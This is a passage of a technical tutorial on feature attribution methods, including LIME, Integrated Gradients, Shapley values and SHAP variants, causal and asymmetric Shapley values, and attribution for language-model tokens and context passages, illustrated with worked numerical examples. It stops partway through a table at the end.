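With a = 1 and b = 3, the output is 2 + 3 = 5. The first term depends on a alone and the second on both inputs. We know exactly how this model works, so any disagreement below comes from the methods.

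### Gradients and removal

The *gradient* is the slope of the output with respect to each input, measured at the input values being explained. Here ∂f/∂a = 2 + b = 5 and ∂f/∂b = a = 1, so raising a by 0.01 raises the output by 0.05, and raising b by 0.01 raises it by 0.01. For a neural network, a single backward pass gives the slopes for all inputs at once, so this method needs the least computation.

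The gradient at a single point can miss an input's large effect on the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that equals x up to x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though reducing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Removal, also known as leave-one-out or occlusion, measures larger changes. It replaces one input at a time with a *baseline* value that stands for its absence:

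score of input i = f(x) − f(x with input i at its baseline)

With a baseline of (0, 0), removing a lowers the output from 5 to 0, and removing b lowers it from 5 to 2. The scores are 5 and 3, which add up to 8, more than the output. The product ab contributes 3 and disappears when either input is removed, so both scores include it. When inputs duplicate each other, the scores can add up to less than the output. If the output is the larger of two equal inputs, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero.

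### LIME

LIME (short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) removes several inputs at a time and summarises the results with a linear function. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can understand, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. Make many versions with random parts missing, and run the model on each.
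3. Give each version z a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear function g of which parts are present, usually limited to a few parts, by minimising Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))².

The coefficients of g are the scores. For our function there are only four versions. Suppose that each one enters the fit once, and that every missing input halves its weight:

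| Inputs present | Output | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 5 | 1 |
| a only | 2 | ½ |
| b only | 0 | ½ |
| neither | 0 | ¼ |

The best fit gives a score of 4 to a and 2 to b. It puts the original output at 4.67 instead of 5, because a linear function cannot reproduce the product. If the weights fall off much faster, the scores approach the removal scores of 5 and 3. With equal weights, the scores are 3.5 and 1.5. The scores therefore depend on σ, which has no natural value.

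Even a rough summary can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it classified 94 per cent of held-out posts correctly. For one post, LIME gave high scores to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appears in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those posts are in the atheism class. The held-out posts had the same pattern, so testing on them could not reveal the shortcut. However, LIME scores only the parts of an input that it removes. If those parts are image patches, the scores can't show that a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone.

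### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed to deal with flat regions by following the gradient all the way from the baseline x′ to the input x. Integrated Gradients moves along the straight line between them and gives input i the score

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Each input's score is the change in that input multiplied by its average slope along the path. At a fraction α of the way from (0, 0) to (1, 3), a = α and b = 3α. The slope for a is 2 + 3α, which averages 3.5, and a changes by 1, so its score is 3.5. The slope for b is α, which averages ½, and b changes by 3, so its score is 1.5. In the example with the flat region, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so x scores 2 × ½ = 1, which is the full rise.

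A program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a number of points, typically 20 to 300. With 20 points, one at the end of each of 20 equal steps, the scores for our function are 3.575 and 1.575. They add up to 5.15 instead of 5, a sign that the steps are too coarse. The method needs a function with usable slopes, so it does not work on decision trees, whose output changes only in jumps.

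### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the earnings of a group among its members. Applied to a prediction, the method starts from the baseline, switches the inputs to their actual values one after another, and records how much each one adds. The amounts depend on the order, so it averages over all orders:

| Order | a adds | b adds |
|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 2 | 3 |
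| b, then a | 5 | 0 |
| Average | 3.5 | 1.5 |

In general, let v(S) be the output when only the inputs in the set S are present. The Shapley value of input i, out of n inputs, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order, and the second is what i adds to S. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built on this formula in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* to create SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a widely used set of methods for computing such scores.

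Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree here because the function is a sum of products in which no input is multiplied by itself. They can disagree on other functions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two inputs, at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Along the straight line from the baseline to (1, 3), x₁ is always the smaller input, so Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. The Shapley values are ½ each, because neither input can raise the output without the other.

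### Completeness and linearity

Both methods have two properties that are often given as reasons to trust them. *Completeness* means that the scores account for the whole difference from the baseline:

Σ φᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

*Linearity* means that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores:

φᵢ(c·f₁ + d·f₂) = c·φᵢ(f₁) + d·φᵢ(f₂)

Because both methods are linear, we can score 2a and ab separately and add the results. The term 2a adds 2 to the score for a and nothing to the score for b. By completeness, the scores for ab must sum to 3, and both methods split this equally, so the totals are 3.5 for a and 1.5 for b. The gradient and removal are also linear, but they are not complete.

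These two properties do not determine the scores, since giving the whole product to a in every model would satisfy both. Further axioms narrow the choice. Lundberg and Lee prove that, once a user has decided how to represent missing inputs, only Shapley values are complete, give missing inputs a score of zero, and are *consistent*. Consistency means that if a model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination, that input's score does not fall. After other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for Integrated Gradients, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) presented four sets of axioms that single out the method among a class of methods.

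Each method is the only one that satisfies its own list of properties, so the user still has to choose a list. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer for min(x₁, x₂) "seems somewhat subjective". The properties also don't guarantee that the scores are useful. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing on some questions about a model.

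### Computing Shapley values

The Shapley formula uses v(S) for every set of inputs. Each input is either in the set or out of it, so n inputs make 2ⁿ sets, and without a shortcut the model has to run on every one. That is 4 runs for our function, about a million for 20 inputs and about 10³⁰ for 100. If v(S) is an average over many baselines, each set takes many runs.

The simplest way to estimate Shapley values without trying every order is to add the inputs in random orders and average how much each one changes the prediction. The typical error falls with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many. With 100 inputs, 1,000 orders take about 100,000 runs of the model.

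Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses regression instead. Like LIME, it fits a linear function to the outputs of versions with missing inputs, but the weight of a set S follows from the theory:

(n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the fit has to match those two outputs exactly. For our function, this means a constant of 0 and scores that add up to 5. The other two sets have equal weight and outputs of 2 (for a) and 0 (for b). The closest pair of scores to 2 and 0 that adds up to 5 is 3.5 and 1.5. Lundberg and Lee prove that a regression over all sets always gives the Shapley values. In practice the program samples some of the sets, and they found that it needs fewer runs than sampling orders for similar accuracy.

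Decision trees allow an exact calculation. A tree sends each case through a series of splits to a leaf, which holds the output. When some inputs are missing, a program follows the usual branch at each split on a known input. At a split on a missing input, it follows both branches and averages their outputs, weighted by the share of training cases that took each branch. Repeating this for every set of missing inputs takes on the order of T × L × 2ⁿ steps for n inputs and T trees with L leaves each.

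*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) presents Tree SHAP, which goes down each tree only once. At every node, it tracks the proportion of input sets of each size that would reach that node, because the Shapley weights depend on set size. At each leaf, it uses these proportions to credit the inputs on the path, and linearity allows it to add up the scores from all trees. This takes on the order of T × L × D² steps, where T is the number of trees, L is the number of leaves per tree and D is the depth of the trees. For 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 inputs, that is about 10⁸ steps instead of 10³⁶, and it took 0.08 seconds.

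Lundberg and colleagues also show that an older method, which needs less computation, can mislead. It follows a patient's path through a decision tree and credits each split with the change in the average prediction. In one example, a tree predicts a risk of 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else, with a quarter of the cases in each leaf. The average is 20, so there are 60 points to explain for a patient with both symptoms. If the tree splits on fever first, the average goes from 20 to 40 to 80, so fever gets 20 and cough gets 40. A second tree adds 10 to the risk of anyone with a cough and splits on cough first. The average then goes from 25 to 50 to 90, so cough gets only 25, although its influence has increased. Its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35.

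### Compared with what?

If we change the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) but keep the same model and prediction, the Shapley values and the Integrated Gradients scores of our function are both 0 for a and 3 for b. The input a already has its baseline value, so the whole rise from 2 to 5 is due to b.

| Method | Baseline | a | b | Meaning of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | none | 5 | 1 | Change in output per unit, for a small change |
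| Removal | (0, 0) | 5 | 3 | Fall in output if only this input returns to its baseline |
| LIME, as above | (0, 0) | 4 | 2 | Slopes of a linear summary of the four versions |
| Shapley, Integrated Gradients | (0, 0) | 3.5 | 1.5 | Shares of the rise from 0 to 5 |
| Shapley, Integrated Gradients | (1, 0) | 0 | 3 | Shares of the rise from 2 to 5 |

All of these rows are valid. The gradient is useful for adjusting an input slightly, and removal is useful for finding out what happens without that input. The 3.5 is harder to use. It is the average of two effects, since switching a between 0 and 1 changes the output by 2 when b is 0 and by 5 when b is 3. Dividing the product equally is a convention for sharing credit, so no experiment on the model could show that it is the right division.

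The choice of baseline can even reverse the sign of a score. In a linear model, the Shapley value of an input is its weight times the difference between its value and the baseline. For the clinic's two-input predictor of diabetes and the patient with a glucose reading of 125 who ate 20 grams of carbohydrate, a baseline of zero gives glucose a score of 2.10 and breakfast −0.13. With the average patient as the baseline (a reading of 115 after 60 grams), glucose scores 0.17 and breakfast +0.27. Breakfast's score changes sign because more carbohydrate lowers the model's estimate, and the patient ate more than zero grams but less than the average. The average patient seems the better comparison here, since no patient has a glucose reading of zero.

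The meaning of zero can also depend on an arbitrary choice about how to code the data. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes a linear model with gender as an input. With a baseline of zero, being male scores 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if they are coded as 1, although the two models make identical predictions. Using the average as the baseline removes this discrepancy, but it compares everyone with a person who is half male and half female. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black picture as the baseline, but then any pixel that is already black scores zero, even if it is part of the object shown, such as a black cat.

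A single neutral baseline may not exist, so many users average over a distribution of baselines. They must then choose whether to draw the missing inputs from their overall distribution (marginal Shapley values) or from their distribution given the known inputs (conditional Shapley values). The results differ when inputs are correlated.

### What a user has to report

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey these methods, conclude that all of them rely on assumptions, and propose a checklist of what studies should state. Three of the items determine what the scores measure: the output being explained, the baseline, and the treatment of missing inputs.

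The first is easy to overlook. Suppose a lender approves an application when our function exceeds 4. With Shapley values and baseline (0, 0), input a gets more than twice as much credit as b for the output of 5. For the approval, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, each input gets ½, because neither can bring the function above 4 without the other. If the lender lowers the threshold to 1, a gets all the credit for the approval, because it is enough by itself and b is not. The same issue arises when a classifier produces both a probability and the unbounded score used to compute it.

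Users should also state what counts as one input, since scores for pixels are not comparable with scores for patches. Other items describe the calculation: the path or the method of sampling sets, the number of steps or samples, and the random seed. The rest cover evidence, such as tests of whether the scores respond to changes in the model, and the method's known weaknesses in that setting. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two methods is informative about a model only if the methods share these choices. By that standard, the disagreement between gradient and removal in the table above is not informative about f.

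### Tokens and passages

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its response one token at a time. The output to explain is often the log-probability of the whole response:

log p(response | prompt) = Σ log p(token t | prompt, response tokens before t)

To measure how part of a prompt affects a response, a program removes that part and recalculates the probability of the original response. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) does this for eight models. The model does not write a new response, because that would change the text being explained.

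Gradients can only be computed for numerical inputs, so gradient methods work on a token's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents it in the network, and combine the results into one score per token. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) present gradient methods for explaining three different outputs: the score of one possible next token, the whole distribution over next tokens, or the model's confidence. They tested the methods by removing tokens, using six models and two datasets. The methods for the whole distribution and for confidence did better than established gradient methods in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

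Each token of a language model's response becomes an input for the next one, so attribution scores depend on which inputs can receive credit. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", much of it goes to "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely. If the method holds the French words fixed and scores only the prompt, most of the credit goes to "black". Both results are correct, but only the second explains where the meaning of "noir" came from.

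Nguyen measured how much this matters by applying Integrated Gradients to a small open model on 120 factual questions. The model's own earlier tokens received 29 per cent of the total attribution and the question only 25 per cent. Similar scores for a summary would not show that the source document had little to do with a false statement in it. The same experiments showed that the scores can fall well short of completeness, because the model sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks and the selection can change abruptly on the way from the baseline to the input. Holding the selection fixed makes the shortfall much smaller.

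Long prompts also make it impractical to score single tokens. Exact Shapley values for a prompt of 1,000 tokens would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ runs, one for each subset, but only 1,024 if the prompt is scored as ten passages. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) also prefers larger units because a token is ambiguous without the sentence around it. Its method uses a separate model to score how well prompt sentences fit response sentences, so it does not need to query the language model again for each explanation. This saves money, but the scores are only as good as the separate model. Developers who still want token scores can avoid repeated runs by passing the output score back through the layers, dividing it among the inputs to each layer. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) applies one such method, AttnLRP,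 to prompts that ask a language model to design optimisation algorithms.

*Context attribution* scores the documents or passages that a developer supplies along with a question. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compares four methods that build on ideas from this section. ContextCite removes random sets of passages and fits a linear function, much as LIME does. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out with less compute, TracLLM combines leave-one-out with a search through long contexts, and TokenShapley uses Shapley-style values for single tokens.

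All four methods have trouble with passages whose content the model learned in training. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 without any passages and 0.96 with them. The log-probability rises by only about 0.01, so a complete method has almost nothing to distribute among the passages, even if one of them states the answer outright. Trinh and colleagues compared each method's ranking of passages before and after they trained the model on some of the same material. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the rankings was 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. Such training can also change a model in other ways, so reduced dependence on the passages may not explain all of the difference. A low score is still correct for a developer who wants to know whether deleting a passage would change the response, but it misleads a reader who wants to know which passage supports the answer.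 A system that discards low-scoring passages could also throw away the evidence needed to check the answer.

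## Do attribution scores describe the model or the world?

For Shapley values, the answer depends on what replaces a missing input. Conditional values use replacements that fit the known inputs, so the scores also reflect the data. Marginal values use replacements drawn without regard to the known inputs, so the scores describe only the model.

### An input the model never reads

Janzing and colleagues give an example with two inputs that are always equal, 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The model returns the first input, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. For the case (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is ½, which leaves ½ to divide between the inputs.

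| Known inputs | Average output, conditional | Average output, marginal |
|---|---|---|
| None | ½ | ½ |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | ½ |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only when x₂ alone is known. In the conditional version, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so x₂ adds ½ if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. Both features therefore score ¼. In the marginal version, x₂ never adds anything, so x₁ scores ½ and x₂ scores 0.

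Weaker correlations have a weaker version of the same effect. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works it out for a linear model β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ whose inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The conditional score of x₁ is

β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

If the model ignores x₁, then β₁ = 0 and the conditional score for x₁ is ρβ₂x₁/2. The marginal score is β₁x₁ whatever the correlation, so it is zero for an ignored input.

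### The argument for marginal values

Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal values are the right ones for explaining a program. Two features may be linked in the world, but typing a 1 into the first field of a program does not change the second field. The effect of setting x₁ is therefore

E[output | do(x₁)] = average of f(x₁, X₂) over the overall distribution of X₂

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using conditional averages to fill in missing inputs, and used marginal averages as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal averages were the right choice, and that later attempts to bring the approximation closer to the conditional average were a mistake.

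Rozenfeld considers the conditional approach fundamentally flawed because it implicitly treats a correlation as if it were causation in both directions. In the example above, a causal account could give the whole ½ to x₁ if x₁ causes x₂, or to x₂ if x₂ causes x₁. The conditional scores of ¼ each are the average of these two accounts.

That objection only works against someone who reads the scores as effects. Learning that x₂ is 1 reveals that the output is 1, and a conditional score is a reasonable measure of that information, but it is wrong as a measure of which inputs the program responds to.

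### Impossible inputs and indirect influence

Computing marginal values requires the model's output for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. Frye, Rowat and Feige point out in *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) that in census data the method can combine "never married" with "husband". Rozenfeld gives the example of a child under 16 with a driving licence, but regards such cases as a practical problem of sparse data and poor extrapolation.

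The problem is serious when the data don't determine how the model behaves on such inputs. In Janzing and colleagues' example, the functions x₁, x₂ and 11x₁ − 10x₂ give the same output for every case that can occur. At (1, 1), the marginal scores for the two features are ½ and 0 under the first function, 0 and ½ under the second, and 5.5 and −5 under the third. The conditional scores are ¼ and ¼ under all three. The marginal scores correctly reflect how the functions differ, but the data did not determine which one the developer would end up with.

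Another objection is that marginal values ignore how the inputs affect one another. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) discusses a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the season and the weather. Suppose, with simplified numbers, that the model predicts 100 more rentals for every extra degree and ignores the date. The average temperature is 15 degrees over the year, 18 in October and 7 in December. On a 13-degree day in either month, the prediction is 200 rentals below average. Marginal values attribute the whole difference to temperature on both days, even though 13 degrees is cold for October and warm for December.

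Janzing and colleagues would reply that this is how the program works, since changing the date in its input has no effect. Heskes and colleagues want to explain the prediction to somebody who thinks about seasons and weather, which requires a causal graph of how the inputs affect one another in the world.

### Asymmetric Shapley values

Frye and colleagues' asymmetric Shapley values average only over the orders in which known causes come before their effects. The method still draws missing inputs from the conditional distribution, so it does not intervene on anything. A cause gets credit for everything its value reveals about later inputs, with no separate score for its direct effect. Each later input gets credit for what it adds.

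In the rental example, the date comes first. Knowing that it is October raises the expected prediction by 300, and learning the temperature then lowers it by 500:

| Version | October: date | October: temperature | December: date | December: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | −200 | 0 | −200 |
| Asymmetric | +300 | −500 | −800 | +600 |
| Causal (Heskes and colleagues) | +150 | −350 | −400 | +200 |

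The scores still add up to −200 each day, but two inputs that contribute equally no longer need equal scores. The user can supply as little as one known cause. Without any causal knowledge, the method reduces to ordinary conditional values.

Frye and colleagues applied the asymmetric method to a neural network that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight inputs. Sex had a fairly low ordinary score but the highest asymmetric one, accounting for about 3 percentage points of the model's 85 per cent accuracy. Sex helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours, and the ordinary method splits the credit for that information between sex and those inputs.

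The order assigned to the inputs can change their scores even when neither input affects the other. Suppose a model outputs 1 if two independent binary inputs differ and 0 if they are the same, and both values of each input are equally common. When the output is 1, each input has an ordinary score of ¼. Heskes and colleagues note that declaring that the first input precedes the second changes the scores to 0 for the first and ½ for the second.

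### Causal Shapley values

Heskes and colleagues keep all the orders and change how the missing inputs are filled in. They set the known features by intervention in the world, and the missing ones then take the values that would follow:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

where S is the set of known inputs. Setting the date to October makes the expected temperature 18, but setting the temperature to 13 does not change the date. If the date comes first it adds 300, and if it comes second it adds nothing because the model never reads it. The average is +150.

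Each contribution then splits into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in output when the model receives the new value but the other missing inputs keep their previous distribution. The indirect effect is the further change when those inputs respond to the intervention. The date's +150 is entirely indirect, and the temperature's −350 is entirely direct.

Conditional values give the same scores in this example, but they would not change if temperature caused the date. Causal values would then equal the marginal ones, 0 and −200. Causal and asymmetric values can differ when two features have a hidden common cause. Suppose a model reads only whether a person has sleep apnoea, and a genetic predisposition raises the risk of both apnoea and obesity. If neither condition affects the other, setting obesity by intervention has no effect on apnoea, so causal values give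 obesity no credit. The asymmetric method gives it some because obesity is still evidence of apnoea.

Heskes and colleagues ask the user for a partial order of groups of inputs instead of every causal arrow. For each group, the user also specifies whether its members correlate because of a hidden common cause or because they influence one another. The software package *shapr* (2025) requires the same information for causal values, but only the order for asymmetric ones. It must also estimate the distributions from data, which can make causal values require considerably more computation than marginal ones.

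Heskes and colleagues used rental data from Washington to compare a day in October with one in December. Both days were about 13 degrees, and their model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. For both predictions, marginal values gave almost all the weight to temperature, asymmetric values gave most of it to the season, and causal values were in between. They preferred the causal explanation because it seemed more natural, but had not yet tested this with users.

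### Credit for arrows instead of inputs

Both methods divide credit between the date and the temperature, although the date acts through the temperature. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) avoids this by scoring the arrows of the graph, each of which carries a value from a cause to its effect. To remove an arrow, the program computes the effect from the cause's baseline value instead of its current one.

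Suppose the graph for the October day has a separate node for weather that is unusual for the time of year. The arrow from date to temperature gets +300, the one from unusual weather to temperature gets −500, and the one from temperature to the model gets −200. For any line drawn across the graph between the original causes and the output, the scores on the arrows that cross it add up to −200. These scores are the marginal ones if the line is right next to the model, and they show where the prediction ultimately came from if the line is right after the original causes.

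Wang and colleagues use this to reconcile the two sides of the debate. Scores that seem unfaithful to the model can be faithful to a larger "model" that includes some of the causal relations between the inputs. But the method needs a complete causal graph of the inputs and a way to compute each input from its causes.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* that Shapley Flow assigns only nodes without incoming arrows a contribution of their own. Without the extra weather node, Shapley Flow could not separate the temperature's own variation from the variation due to the season. Adding up the values on all of a feature's outgoing arrows can also count the same influence twice, once on its way to the temperature and again on its way to the model.

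Their own method, DAG-SHAP, also intervenes on arrows. It fixes the value that one arrow transmits without changing the cause's other arrows. An arrow into a feature must come before the arrows out of it, and a feature's score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing arrows.

The difference from asymmetric values appears when a cause and its effect interact. Let f = x₁x₂ and X₂ = X₁ + W, where W is noise. Everything is 0 at the baseline, and in the case to explain X₁ = 1 and W = 1, so X₂ = 2 and the output is 2. Three orders are possible:

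| Order in which the arrows are fixed | X₁ → X₂ adds | X₁ → model adds | X₂ → model adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ → X₂, X₁ → model, X₂ → model | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X₁ → X₂, X₂ → model, X₁ → model | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| X₁ → model, X₁ → X₂, X₂ → model | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | ⅓ | 1 | ⅔ |

The score of X₁ is 4/3, of which 1 is direct and 1/3 is indirect, and the score of X₂ is 2/3. Asymmetric values give 1 to each, because X₁ always comes first and so never gets credit for its interaction with the full value of X₂. Causal values give 3/2 to X₁ and 1/2 to X₂.

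Sun and colleagues illustrate arrow interventions with Y = max(X₁, X₂), where X₁ is uniform between 0 and 1 and X₂ is X₁ plus independent noise with the same distribution. For X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2, they report scores of 3/2 for X₁ and ½ for X₂, compared with ¾ and 5/4 for causal values, and argue that X₁ deserves the larger share. But they subtract a starting output of 0, while the average output with nothing fixed is 1. With that correction, arrow interventions give ½ to each input, and causal values give ¼ to X₁ and ¾ to X₂. Arrow interventions still give X₁ more credit than causal values do, but no longer more than they give X₂.

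In a test on artificial data with a neural network, DAG-SHAP had an average error of 6.84 against the reference scores, compared with 19.80 for marginal values and 58.75 for causal ones. The reference scores came from splitting each cause into separate copies for its different effects, scoring the copies with asymmetric causal values and adding up the results. DAG-SHAP separates effects in much the same way, so it was always likely to agree best with this reference. It was also given the correct graph.

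### Why breakfast gets no credit

The versions above explain a model's output. Martin and Haufe instead ask which inputs are relevant to the outcome itself, and their example is the diabetes clinic, with glucose reading G, breakfast carbohydrate C and diabetes Y. They begin with ordinary Shapley values in which v(S) is E[Y | S], the best possible prediction of diabetes from the inputs in S. For breakfast this means

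score of C = ½ [E(Y | C) − E(Y)] + ½ [E(Y | G, C) − E(Y | G)]

For the two patients with a reading of 125, the probability of diabetes is 0.15 before any measurement and 0.07 given the reading alone. Given both inputs, it is 0.96 for the patient who ate 20 grams and almost zero for the one who ate 100.

| Term | 20 grams | 100 grams |
|---|---|---|
| C alone: E(Y given C) − E(Y) | 0 | 0 |
| C after observing G: E(Y given G, C) − E(Y given G) | +0.88 | −0.07 |
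| **Ordinary score of C** | **+0.44** | **−0.04** |
| C after setting G: E(Y given C, do(G)) − E(Y given do(G)) | 0 | 0 |
| **cc-Shapley score of C** | **0** | **0** |

The ordinary scores make it look as if a large breakfast protects against diabetes. They come entirely from the term that conditions on the reading, which is a collider.

The "cc" in cc-Shapley stands for causal context. The method intervenes on the inputs already known, which form the context, and only observes the input it is scoring. If somebody sets the meter to 125, that fully explains the reading, so the reading is not evidence about breakfast or diabetes. The probability of diabetes is then 0.15 whatever the patient ate, and the term that produced the spurious credit is zero.

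The score of G does not change. It is

½ [E(Y | G) − E(Y)] + ½ [E(Y | G, do(C)) − E(Y | do(C))]

Nothing in the graph causes C, so setting breakfast to 20 grams and observing a breakfast of 20 grams give the same probabilities. The reading's two terms are −0.08 and +0.81 for the patient with the small breakfast, and −0.08 and −0.15 for the other, which gives scores of 0.36 and −0.11. Knowing about breakfast still makes the reading more informative, but that gain counts toward the reading's score. However, the cc-Shapley scores are not complete. For the patient with the small breakfast, they leave 0.44 of the rise from 0.15 to 0.96 unassigned, while the ordinary scores account for all of it.

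Intervening on the scored input as well would remove too much. Martin and Haufe show that do-Shapley, an earlier method that does this, gives both inputs zero because neither causes diabetes. Causal Shapley values also intervene on everything, but they explain the program's output, which both inputs cause. For the clinic's linear predictor, they give breakfast +0.13 and −0.13, which correctly describes a program that subtracts 0.0067 for every gram.

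Asymmetric values can also give breakfast a score of zero if E[Y | S] replaces the model's output, because C comes before G in the graph. But they give X credit when X affects Y through M and none when Y affects X through M, because in the second case M has to come first and X adds nothing to it. A cc-Shapley value gives X some credit in both cases, because it always includes a term for the input on its own.

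Martin and Haufe also simulate patients in whom a high body-mass index raises the risk of diabetes, and both the high index and diabetes raise the glucose reading. Ordinary Shapley values make a high index look protective, and cc-Shapley reverses this.

Knowing about breakfast still improves the prediction despite its score of zero, so a clinic has reason to keep asking about it. cc-Shapley values can't show whether a particular program uses breakfast, because their calculation does not involve that program. Calculating them requires a causal graph that includes the outcome and has no hidden confounders. It also requires fitting new models for every input and every set of other inputs, which soon takes too much computation as inputs are added.

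### When the graph is unknown or wrong

A wrong arrow can bring back the error the method was meant to remove. Suppose a user of cc-Shapley believes that a high glucose reading causes diabetes, and that breakfast influences both. Under this graph, setting the meter to 125 would change the probability of diabetes, and the program would estimate that change from the observed data. Breakfast would then get a score of about +0.37 for the patient who ate 20 grams. The clinic's data could not refute this graph, because it has an arrow between every pair of variables and so does not require any of them to be independent.

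Data sometimes help identify the right graph. Breakfast and diabetes are independent in the clinic's records but become dependent given the reading, which suggests that the reading is a collider if there are no hidden common causes. Date and temperature alone show no such pattern. In an experiment with 3,000 simulated linear systems, Martin and Haufe learned the graphs from data, and their method removed the collider effect. But they had given the systems non-normal noise, which their learning algorithm requires.

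Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, propose a method for users who don't have a graph. It works in four steps:

1. Learn a graph from the data with the PC algorithm.
2. Estimate each input's total effect Wᵢ on the real outcome, averaging over the graphs that fit the data equally well.
3. Compute Shapley values with missing inputs filled in along the graph, and multiply each by |Wᵢ| / Σ|Wⱼ|.
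4. Rescale the scores so that they add up to the difference between the prediction and the average.

In one test, smoking and stress raised both the risk of lung cancer and coffee consumption, and coffee had no effect on the risk. Kernel SHAP gave coffee a score of 1.95 and Causal SHAP gave it zero. The reference scores came from a model trained without coffee, so the test was set up to favor a score of zero. If the model being explained does use coffee, an auditor cannot tell this from a score of zero.

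The third step mixes up the model and the world, because it multiplies a score for the model's output by an effect on the real outcome. At the clinic, neither the reading nor breakfast has any effect on diabetes, so the multiplier would be 0/0 for both.

Ng and colleagues also tested the method on two medical datasets by giving a model its inputs in order of importance and measuring how well it predicted. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 for irritable bowel syndrome and 0.6271 for colorectal cancer. The best competitors scored 0.8589 and 0.6263, differences much smaller than the variation of about 0.02 between runs. This test measures whether the top-ranked inputs predict well, so even a clear win would not have shown that the learned graph was right. The method assumes that there are no hidden common causes, and Ng and colleagues leave fuller treatment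 of uncertainty about the graph to future work. The PC algorithm often found no causes in the real datasets that Nastl and Hardt studied.

A user who doesn't trust the graph can compute the scores under several plausible graphs and see which conclusions hold under all of them. If the question is only about the model, the user can use marginal values, which need no graph.

### Choosing a version

| Question asked | Suitable version | Knowledge required |
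|---|---|---|
| Which inputs does the program respond to when someone edits them? | Marginal | Access to the program and a sample of inputs |
| What does learning an input reveal about the output? | Conditional | How the inputs are distributed given one another |
| How much of the prediction can early causes account for before later inputs are known? | Asymmetric | The conditional distributions and at least a partial causal order |
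| How would the output respond if the real features changed and affected one another? | Causal | A partial causal order, and whether hidden common causes link inputs of equal rank |
| Along which causal paths does influence reach the output? | Shapley Flow or DAG-SHAP | A complete graph of the inputs and how each depends on its causes |
| Which inputs are informative about the real outcome, without credit for correcting other inputs? | cc-Shapley | A complete graph that includes the outcome, with no hidden confounders |

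## How reliable are attribution scores?

Even with a version that suits the question, people often draw conclusions from the scores that don't follow. For the most popular methods, a positive score for income does not imply that a higher income would raise the output, and a score of zero does not imply that income makes no difference.

### Same score, different behaviour

Take three models with a single input x. We want to explain their outputs at x = 1, with a baseline of 0.

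| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score of x | Gradient at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
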